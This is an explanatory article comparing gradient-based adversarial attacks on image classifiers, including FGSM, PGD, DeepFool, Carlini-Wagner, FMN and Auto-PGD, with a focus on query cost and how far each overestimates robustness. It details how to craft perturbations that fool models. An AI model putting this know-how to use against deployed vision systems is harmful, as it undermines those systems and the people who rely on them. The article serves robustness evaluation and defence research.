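# Speed versus reliability in gradient-based adversarial attacks

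## What does an adversarial attack measure, and what does it cost?

An adversarial attack takes an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly and searches for a small change that makes the model err. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks that classify images. People run attacks partly for security and partly to find failures that ordinary testing would rarely expose. For example, if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Researchers therefore use attacks mainly to estimate how robust a model is, based on the share of inputs that survive the attack.

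Some adversarial attacks need only a few passes through the model for each image, while others need thousands. The faster attacks tend to miss adversarial examples that a longer search can find. How much reliability a tester gives up for speed, and whether that tradeoff is necessary, depends on what the attack measures.

### Scores, gradients and norms

An image classifier takes pixel values, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The margin is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if a wrong class scores higher.

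A loss is a single number, computed from the model's output, that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas a gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss (or to lower the margin, which has much the same effect). The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to obtain the logits, and a backward pass, which works from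 the loss back to the pixels. The attacker needs full access to the model to do this.

"Small" needs a definition too, and a norm supplies one. Four are in common use:

- The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values have changed.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old and the new input.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

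The four norms can give very different sizes for the same change. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, produces a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.7 in ℓ2, 96 in ℓ1 and 3,072 in ℓ0. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all four norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first change and an ℓ0 limit of ten values allows only the second, so robustness under one norm is a poor guide to robustness under another.

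In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example relative to an image that the model classifies correctly. It is any valid image within a distance ε of the original for which the model gives a wrong class the highest score. The limit ε is called the perturbation size. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class. It also covers only a narrow part of what a real adversary could do. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but argue that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

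### Two kinds of attack

A fixed-size attack looks for any change within a given size limit ε that makes the model misclassify an image. Formally, it maximises the loss over all changes no larger than ε. The attack either succeeds or fails on each image, so the natural summary is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which it finds an adversarial example. Robust accuracy describes the same result from the defender's side, as the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

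A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that makes the model err. The result for each image is a distance, the size of the change it finds, and testers usually report the median over all images.

The second kind of attack gives more information per run. If it finds distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for four images, robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.6 and 25% at ε = 1, and the tester can plot the whole curve from that one run. A fixed-size attack needs a new run for each value of ε. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes this of projected gradient descent (PGD), the best-known fixed-size attack, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. A tester can also use a fixed-size attack to find minimum distances by searching for the smallest ε at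 which it succeeds, but the search requires extra passes.

### The one-sided error

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone with the model can check it in one forward pass. The search can also miss an example that exists within the limit, so a failed attack doesn't show that there is none. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the distance found by a minimum-norm attack is an upper bound on the true smallest distance, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is.

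How much an attack overestimates a network's robustness is usually unknown, because checking every permitted change to an image is computationally intractable in general. For small networks, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) obtained exact values in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their networks consist of linear operations and units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent which of these two states a unit is in. For many units, the permitted changes are too small to alter the state, so no variable is needed. Checking whether any permitted change lifts a wrong class above the right one then becomes an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a solver that runs to the end returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

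They applied this to MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers and compared the result with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm. The figures below are for one architecture, with a separately trained network at each perturbation size.

| ε | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
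| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is nearly exact at ε = 0.1 but almost ten points too high at ε = 0.4. That gap understates the failure at ε = 0.4, because PGD missed about 43% of the images that could be broken. The network classified 73.9% of the images correctly, and 22.9 percentage points of these were breakable. PGD broke 13.1 points and missed 9.8. The misses clustered among images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit. These are small networks on an easy task, so the percentages do not carry over to larger models, but they show that a respectable attack can be badly wrong without any sign of it in its own output.

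Verification methods that stop short of an exact answer err in the opposite direction from attacks. They certify some images as safe and leave the rest undecided, so the certified share is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the network at ε = 0.4, the best earlier certificate guaranteed a robust accuracy of only 37.5%, while the true value was 51.0%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the certified share "robust accuracy", a term also used for the upper bound obtained from an attack.

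Because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, adding a second attack can improve the estimate even if its success rate is lower. For example, if a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and attack A breaks 40 of those, the estimated robust accuracy is 50%. Attack B breaks only 35, which on its own would give 55%. But 5 of those 35 images survived A, so the two attacks together break 45, and robust accuracy is at most 45%. Choosing A alone for its higher success rate would have left the estimate at 50%.

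This is why Carlini and colleagues ask testers to count success image by image over all attacks, instead of reporting the average of each attack and picking the best. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure, so five points should not be taken as typical. (Success rates themselves need some care. Attack A broke 40 of the 90 images worth attacking, or 44%. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack implementations, divide by all the images and define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate, which makes A's rate 50%.)

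A high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a tester who has only the number cannot tell which. More computation can lower the estimate but never raise it, so anyone who wants a model to look robust has an incentive to stop the attack early.

### What an attack costs

The most portable measure of an attack's compute is the number of queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. A gradient step usually takes two. Counting queries allows different kinds of attack to be compared fairly. For example, *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) gave its own gradient-based attack 1,000 steps and a rival that uses only forward passes 2,000, so that both made about the same number of queries.

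Even within one attack, the number of queries needed varies widely from image to image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with ε = 4/255 on an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack succeeded on the median image after three steps, or about six queries. Other images can take thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the long-standing recommendation is to run at least 1,000 steps per image. They estimate that evaluating the ImageNet test set this way takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the full training set.

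Many papers report an attack's computation as a number of iterations, which is a poor measure because the work per iteration varies. Restarts also repeat the entire run from another starting point, so 100 gradient steps take 200 queries with one starting point but 1,000 with five. Some attacks contain an internal search. The widely used Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, repeats its optimisation with different weights to find the right balance between the size of the change and the error it causes. The amount of work also depends on how an attack is programmed. *AttackBench* found versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack that compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

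More iterations don't necessarily make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, and called it "misleading" to judge an attack's strength by the number of iterations. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the iterations to see whether the success rate rises. If it doesn't, the attack has probably reached its limit, though a different attack might still succeed more often.

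The computation an attack needs also depends on the model under test. Scionis and colleagues compared their own method with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is the standard test for image classifiers, on 13 models under the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per image. It needed the fewest on a model that it fooled on every image, and the most on a model that withstood it on about 68% of the images, because an image that survives has to go through the whole sequence. Robust models therefore take more queries to test, provided that the software stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three popular libraries did not check for this and ran every image to the last step.

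Running time is what ultimately matters to a tester, but it depends on the code and hardware as well as the attack. *AttackBench* includes PGD and the basic iterative method, which are nearly the same attack except that PGD starts from a random point. On CIFAR-10, the two used 1,990 and 1,988 queries, but PGD took 282 seconds and the basic iterative method took 692 in the versions listed, which came from different libraries. Query counts leave out any work an attack does between passes, so a fair comparison needs both figures.

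### "Fast but brittle"

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the present wording of the contrast between speed and reliability. It described gradient-based attacks as "fast but brittle" and attacks that observe only the model's scores or final decision as "fairly reliable but slow". The latter are slow because, without a gradient, the attacker has to find a promising direction by trial and error. Carlini and colleagues wrote in the same year that it was not unusual for such attacks to need more than 100,000 queries, while gradient-based attacks generally converged within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Brendel and colleagues attributed the brittleness to badly chosen settings, too few steps, and gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist.

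Their remedy was itself a gradient-based attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, typically far from the original, and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original image. On one defended MNIST model, the median change it found had an ℓ2 size of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A tester using only the older attack would have overestimated that model's robustness by a factor of nearly three.

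Since then, the contrast between fast and reliable attacks has shifted to one among attacks that can all use gradients. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing ℓ0 attacks were "either accurate but slow or fast but inaccurate", and all the attacks they cited could use gradients. The slow ones included the ℓ0 version of Brendel's own 2019 attack, which was meant to solve the problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) draws the same contrast between two even more closely related methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability, while PGD repeats that step many times.

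## How do the fastest attacks work?

The fastest gradient-based attacks treat the model as if it were linear around the image. For a linear model, a short formula gives the most damaging change of a given size without a search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this formula once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies it many times in small steps, and DeepFool uses it to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

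### The fast gradient sign method

Let L(x) be the loss on an image x with n pixel values, and let g be its gradient, which has one entry per pixel value. If the attacker adds a small change δ, the loss becomes approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore treat every pixel value separately, raising it by ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative:

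δ = ε · sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This sum grows with the number of pixel values, which is the paper's explanation for why changes too small to see can cause misclassification. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the predicted rise is 0.96 if ε = 8/255 and the average absolute gradient entry is 0.01.

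Taking only the sign of the gradient ignores how strongly each pixel value affects the loss, but it is the best choice under the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.03. FGSM changes the values by (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.0186. A change in proportion to the gradient, (0.03, −0.006, 0.0012), would give only 0.0156, because it leaves most of the allowed change to the second and third values unused. Under the ℓ2 norm, the proportional change is best. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared three attacks on ImageNet at an equal total amount of change, and the repeated form of FGSM needed the most iterations.

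FGSM needs one forward pass and one backward pass (two queries), plus another forward pass to check whether the attack worked. No gradient-based attack can use fewer passes.

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most harmful change within the limit, because the gradient has the same sign pattern everywhere. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With more than two classes, FGSM can miss the worst case even on a linear model, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the combination may not be the best direction towards any of them.

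FGSM often works on neural networks even though they are not linear. In the same setting, it fooled a small undefended network on 89.4% of the MNIST test images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) shows that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best possible change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. In real networks, the gradient can be far from constant. Many are linear only in patches, and the gradient changes abruptly from one patch to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction, where the attack relies on the linear approximation, than along a random direction.

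### What curvature does to a single step

An example with one adjustable pixel value shows the problem. Let u be the change to that value, which starts at 0 and may rise to at most 1, and let the margin be

m(u) = 0.2 − u + u²

The model is wrong wherever the margin m is negative, which is between u ≈ 0.276 and u ≈ 0.724, so nearly half of the permitted changes produce adversarial examples. At u = 0 the slope of the margin is −1, so the linear approximation is 0.2 − u, which predicts a margin of −0.8 at u = 1. FGSM steps directly to that point. But the u² term, which the approximation omits, raises the actual margin there to 0.2, so the attack fails.

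FGSM would have succeeded with a limit of ε = 0.5, because it would have landed on u = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05. Raising the limit can therefore turn a success into a failure, even though it gives the attacker more changes to choose from. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar effect on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of an undefended network at the smallest limit tested, 2/255. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255 and only approached zero near 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the images either.

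Taking a random step before computing the gradient can strengthen a one-step attack while still requiring only one gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used half of ε for a step with random signs and the other half for a gradient-sign step from the new point. They tested this with a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the model considers least likely. On an undefended ImageNet network, the random step raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step produced an error rate of 86.3%. The random step made a much larger difference on a network trained on one-step attacks.

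It is odd that the random step helps, because the two steps cancel out for about half of the pixel values, so the attack uses less of the permitted change than plain FGSM does. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the loss is less smooth very close to the original image, and that the random step moves the attack out of the area where the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer another explanation for a version that starts from a uniformly random point in the permitted region. They proved that this start reduces the average length of the final change, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Their experiments concerned training rather than testing. The version used by Tramèr and colleagues also shortens the change, so the error rates for that version are compatible with either explanation.

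### Projected gradient descent

A more thorough remedy is to stop trusting the gradient over such a long distance. Kurakin and colleagues applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step, recomputing the gradient each time, and called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made the result, PGD, the standard attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows:

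1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

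In the example, suppose PGD starts from u = 0 with α = 0.25, leaving out the random start for now. The first step moves to u = 0.25, where the margin is 0.0125 and the slope is still negative. The second moves to u = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05, so PGD succeeds where FGSM failed. It uses four queries instead of two. The slope at u = 0.5 is zero, so further steps would not change u.

PGD still ignores curvature within each step, and this can matter a great deal if the step is too long. With α = 0.8, the attack would go from 0 to 0.8, where the margin is 0.04 and the slope is positive, then back to 0, then to 0.8 again, and so on for ever. A thousand steps would do no better than two. (Later versions of PGD avoid this by shortening the step during the run.)

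A random start helps because the attack no longer computes its first gradient at the original image, where Tramèr and colleagues found gradients least trustworthy, and because repeated runs can explore different parts of the permitted region. In the example, the slope at u = 0.9 is positive, so a run that starts there moves back to 0.65. It succeeds after this one step because the margin at 0.65 is about −0.03.

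Mądry and colleagues thought the starting point made little difference to the result. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better solutions, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Similar losses are limited evidence that the starting point doesn't matter, because an image close to the limit can survive one run and fall to another with only a slightly higher loss. On their own MNIST network, using 20 starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

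PGD's running time is proportional to its number of steps. Speed matters most in adversarial training, which attacks the training images again in every round and teaches the model to classify the results correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that training with N steps of PGD typically takes N times as long as ordinary training. Short versions of the attack are therefore popular for training, and many papers also use them for testing. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps and tested it with up to 20, at ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255.

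| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 2 | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 14 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 45.8% |

A tester who relied on FGSM would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. Seven steps of PGD closed a little more than half of that ten-point gap, and 13 more steps closed the rest. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other PGD settings did not lower the accuracy significantly, but a different attack might.

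The same settings are still in use. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains its comparison models with a 10-step attack and tests with 20 steps of PGD, again at ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports accuracy under both FGSM and PGD, with a PGD step size of 2.5ε/T. The attack can therefore travel 2.5ε over its T steps, which is somewhat more than the width of the permitted region, so it can reach any point in the region from any other. With ten steps and ε = 1, the step size is 0.25, as in the example.

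### DeepFool

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is a minimum-norm attack, so it needs no ε. For a linear model, the margin falls to zero on a flat boundary, and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it. If the margin is m and its gradient is w, the shortest change in the ℓ2 norm is

δ = −m · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of w. The length of this change is m/‖w‖, the height of the margin divided by its steepness. For a neural network, DeepFool computes m and w at the current point, takes the step that would bring a linear margin to zero, and repeats this from the new point until the predicted class changes. In one dimension this is Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero.

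In the example, the steps become shorter as the attack closes in on the boundary:

| Step | u | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2667 | 0.0044 | −0.467 |
| 3 | 0.2762 | 0.0001 | −0.448 |

The true boundary is at 0.2764. DeepFool approaches it from the correct side and might never cross it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02. That gives u ≈ 0.282 and a margin of about −0.002, so the model misclassifies the input. PGD stopped at 0.5, nearly twice as far out, because a smaller change has no benefit in a fixed-size attack.

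When there are several wrong classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each and steps towards the nearest, which may not be the one with the highest score. If class A is 2 points behind the correct class and the gap closes at a rate of 1 point per unit of distance, A is 2 units away. If class B is 3 points behind but the gap closes at a rate of 3, B is only 1 unit away. Each class compared requires its own gradient, so implementations commonly consider only the few highest-scoring ones. DeepFool can also be adapted to the ℓ∞ norm, where each step is a multiple of the sign of a gradient, as in FGSM, but DeepFool calculates the multiple from the margin instead of the tester choosing it.

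Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It took four to ten times as long as FGSM on their six networks, while an older optimisation-based attack took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool on the four where they ran both. On those four, which classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, DeepFool's changes were between 3.5 and 5 times smaller than FGSM's in the ℓ2 norm. This comparison favours DeepFool, since FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞, DeepFool's changes were only two or three times smaller. Part of this remaining advantage arose because FGSM used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool could adjust the size of its change to each image.

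DeepFool saves time by always starting from the original image, following a single path and stopping at the first error. The one-dimensional example doesn't show the weakness of this approach, because there is only one direction to go. With thousands of pixel values, each step is at right angles to a different approximate boundary, and the sum of several such steps is generally not the shortest way to the real one. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) found that DeepFool's changes to images for CIFAR-10 networks could often be shrunk by up to about a tenth and still cause an error. The changes also often failed to meet the boundary at a right angle, which the smallest possible change must do. DeepFool's median change had an ℓ2 size of 0.15 and took about 14 gradient computations, whereas the paper's modified version achieved a median of 0.10 with 32.

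## What do slower attacks do with the extra computation?

DeepFool stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, and a single run of PGD follows one path from one starting point. Some slower attacks use the extra computation to shrink a perturbation that already fools the model, while others try new starting points or target different wrong classes. AutoAttack runs several different attacks in sequence.

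### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A minimum-norm attack has to make the model err while keeping the change small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) combines the two aims into one quantity that gradient descent can minimise:

‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the change δ. The second is the margin m, cut off at zero because a minimum-norm attack gains nothing from making a wrong answer more wrong. The weight c determines how much an error is worth compared with a small change. (Carlini and Wagner's own version is targeted, so in place of the margin it uses the amount by which the chosen wrong class trails the highest-scoring other class.)

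The right value of c is hard to find. In the earlier example with one adjustable pixel value, the margin is 0.2 − u + u² and the boundary lies at u ≈ 0.276. With c = 0.5, the sum is smallest at u ≈ 0.167, where the margin is still 0.061. With c = 1, it is smallest at u = 0.25, where the margin is 0.0125. In both cases the attack fails even if gradient descent finds the exact minimum, because the formula gives too much weight to keeping the change small and too little to causing an error. The minimum lies on the boundary only when c is at least about 1.24. This threshold differs from image to image, and the attacker doesn't know it in advance.

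If c is very high, the first steps go wherever the margin falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and gradient descent can settle on an adversarial example much further away than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. They therefore look for the smallest c that works, using a binary search that repeats the whole optimisation for every value it tries.

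In their experiments, the search took 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class, a total of 200,000 steps or about 400,000 queries. Much of this was a precaution, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result. Later users have run much shorter searches, such as the nine rounds of 250 steps in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021). Fixing c also saves time by skipping the search, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out, but the attack then depends on guessing a good value.

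Carlini and Wagner also compared seven ways to express misclassification as a number to minimise. The best produced changes about a third as large as the worst, cross-entropy, which was the usual choice at the time. The gradient of cross-entropy was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original image was far too large near the adversarial example. The margin changes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work for the whole run.

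The extra computation helped against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

### Adjusting the limit during the run

Later minimum-norm attacks avoid the search over c by adjusting the size of the permitted change while the attack is running. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, is essentially PGD with a moving ε. It starts from the original image and repeats these steps:

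1. Compute the margin at the current point and its gradient.
2. Adjust ε, the limit on the size of the change:
   - If the model is wrong, save the change if it is the smallest so far, and reduce ε by a fraction γ.
   - If the model is right but the attack has already found an adversarial example, increase ε by the fraction γ.
   - If the attack has not found one yet, set ε to the current distance from the original plus the estimated distance to the boundary.
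3. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, then pull the result back to within ε of the original image and into the valid pixel range.
4. Reduce γ and the length of the gradient step according to a fixed schedule.

Step 2 uses the same estimate as DeepFool, the margin divided by the size of its gradient. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute entries, as in FGSM. A variant in *HO-FMN* (2024) sets no limit until the attack finds its first adversarial example.

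Suppose the first adversarial example FMN finds lies at a distance of 1.00, the nearest one is at 0.85, and γ is 10%. FMN reduces the limit to 0.90 and may find another adversarial example there. It then lowers the limit to 0.81, where none exists, and raises it to 0.89. With a constant γ, the limit would keep swinging around 0.85, but γ shrinks to about 0.01% by the end of the run, so the swings shrink too. Meanwhile, the gradient steps push the point towards the wrong class and the limit pulls it back towards the original, so it slides along the boundary and ends up closer to the original.

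Each FMN step needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as a PGD step, and a single run finds both the direction and the size of the change to the input. The change isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because the search can settle at a locally closest point on the decision boundary when another part of the boundary is closer.

FMN generalises an earlier attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), which also raises and lowers ε depending on whether the model misclassifies the input. DDN rescales the change to have norm exactly ε after every step, uses cross-entropy, and works only under the ℓ2 norm. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) uses a weight like Carlini and Wagner's c, but updates it throughout a single run and shrinks the change in a separate operation. σ-zero is designed for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient because the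 count changes in jumps. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation and resets the smallest pixel changes to zero, using a threshold that rises while the model is wrong and falls while it is right.

Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under the ℓ2 norm, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 799 passes, DDN 136 and FMN 94. Carlini and Wagner's attack also had a much worse final result, with a median change of 4.22 compared with 1.23 for FMN. On an undefended MNIST network, it took 110 passes and FMN took 16, but their final distances were nearly the same (1.49 and 1.41), so the search over c wasted passes without making the estimate much worse.

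### Following the boundary inwards

The attacks described so far start at or near the original image and search outwards for one that the model misclassifies. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which Brendel and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a remedy for brittle attacks, starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class and moves towards the original. In their experiments, the starting image was the closest such image in the data set. A binary search of up to ten steps along the straight line to the original then finds a point on the decision boundary.

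From there, the attack moves along the boundary towards the original image. At each step, the gradient of the margin gives a flat approximation of the boundary near the current point. The attack then solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to the original that lies on this approximation, within a set distance of the current point, and within the valid pixel range. That distance, the radius of the trust region, limits how far the attack relies on the approximation and is the only setting that needs tuning.

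This approach has two advantages on a defended model. The attack starts with an adversarial example, so it always has one to return, and it computes its gradients near the boundary, where they are most likely to be informative. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack have to start with the gradients around the original image, which a defence may have made useless.

Brendel and colleagues reported large gains on some models and almost none on others. The accuracies below were measured under the ℓ∞ norm, with ε chosen separately for each model, and the distances are median changes under ℓ2.

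| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Brendel-Bethge | Distance, Carlini and Wagner | Distance, Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Undefended ImageNet network | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The MNIST result shows that the two leading attacks of the time could fail badly on a well-known defence, even after Brendel and colleagues tuned their settings for each image, though the CIFAR-10 result shows that they didn't always fail. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. DDN had already reached 1.59 on the MNIST network in the same comparison, and two years later, in tests by Pintor and colleagues, FMN did slightly better on that network than the Brendel-Bethge attack.

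Solving the optimisation problem also takes time that a query count doesn't include. Brendel and colleagues wrote that this had little effect on their attack's running time. Pintor and colleagues confirmed this for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, where Brendel's attack took 27 milliseconds per forward pass and FMN took 25. Under ℓ∞, however, Brendel's attack took 61 milliseconds and FMN still took 25.

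### Restarts and targeted runs

The simplest use of extra computation is to run the same attack again from another random starting point. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has a 10% chance of breaking an image, and the runs are independent, 20 runs have an 88% chance. But restarts can't help if the loss produces misleading gradients that make the attack fail from every starting point.

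A targeted run changes the attack's goal, rather than its starting point, by aiming for one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack on the margin always aims for the wrong class that currently has the highest score. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 points and class B by 3, and that no permitted change can reduce the lead over A below 0.5, but some permitted change would raise B above the correct class. The untargeted attack aims for A, reduces the lead to about 0.5 and gets stuck, because B never becomes the highest-scoring wrong class along the way. A run aimed at B would succeed. Any misclassification counts as a success, so a run aimed at B also succeeds if it ends in class C.

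Carlini and Wagner described an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 20 fixed steps per run. Robust accuracy was 49.95% with an untargeted margin loss, 48.23% when targeting the three highest-scoring wrong classes, and 47.81% when targeting all nine. The first three targets gave most of the reduction with a third of the computation. Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

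Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts of the same attack. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 model, they lowered the estimate from 48.4% to 35.9%. The targeted runs used nearly twice as many steps, but four more untargeted restarts probably would not have closed that gap. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better.

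### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size automatically, so the tester only chooses the number of iterations.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and adds momentum by mixing a quarter of the previous move into each new one. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines its result later. It halves the step in either of two cases:

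- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step there.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the best point it has found so far.

This rule would rescue the PGD run that jumped for ever between u = 0 and u = 0.8 in the earlier example. Only every second jump lowers the margin, so the first checkpoint would halve the step from 0.8 to 0.4. The attack would return to u = 0.8, where the margin is 0.04, and the next step would take it to u = 0.4, where the margin is −0.04. (This leaves out momentum.)

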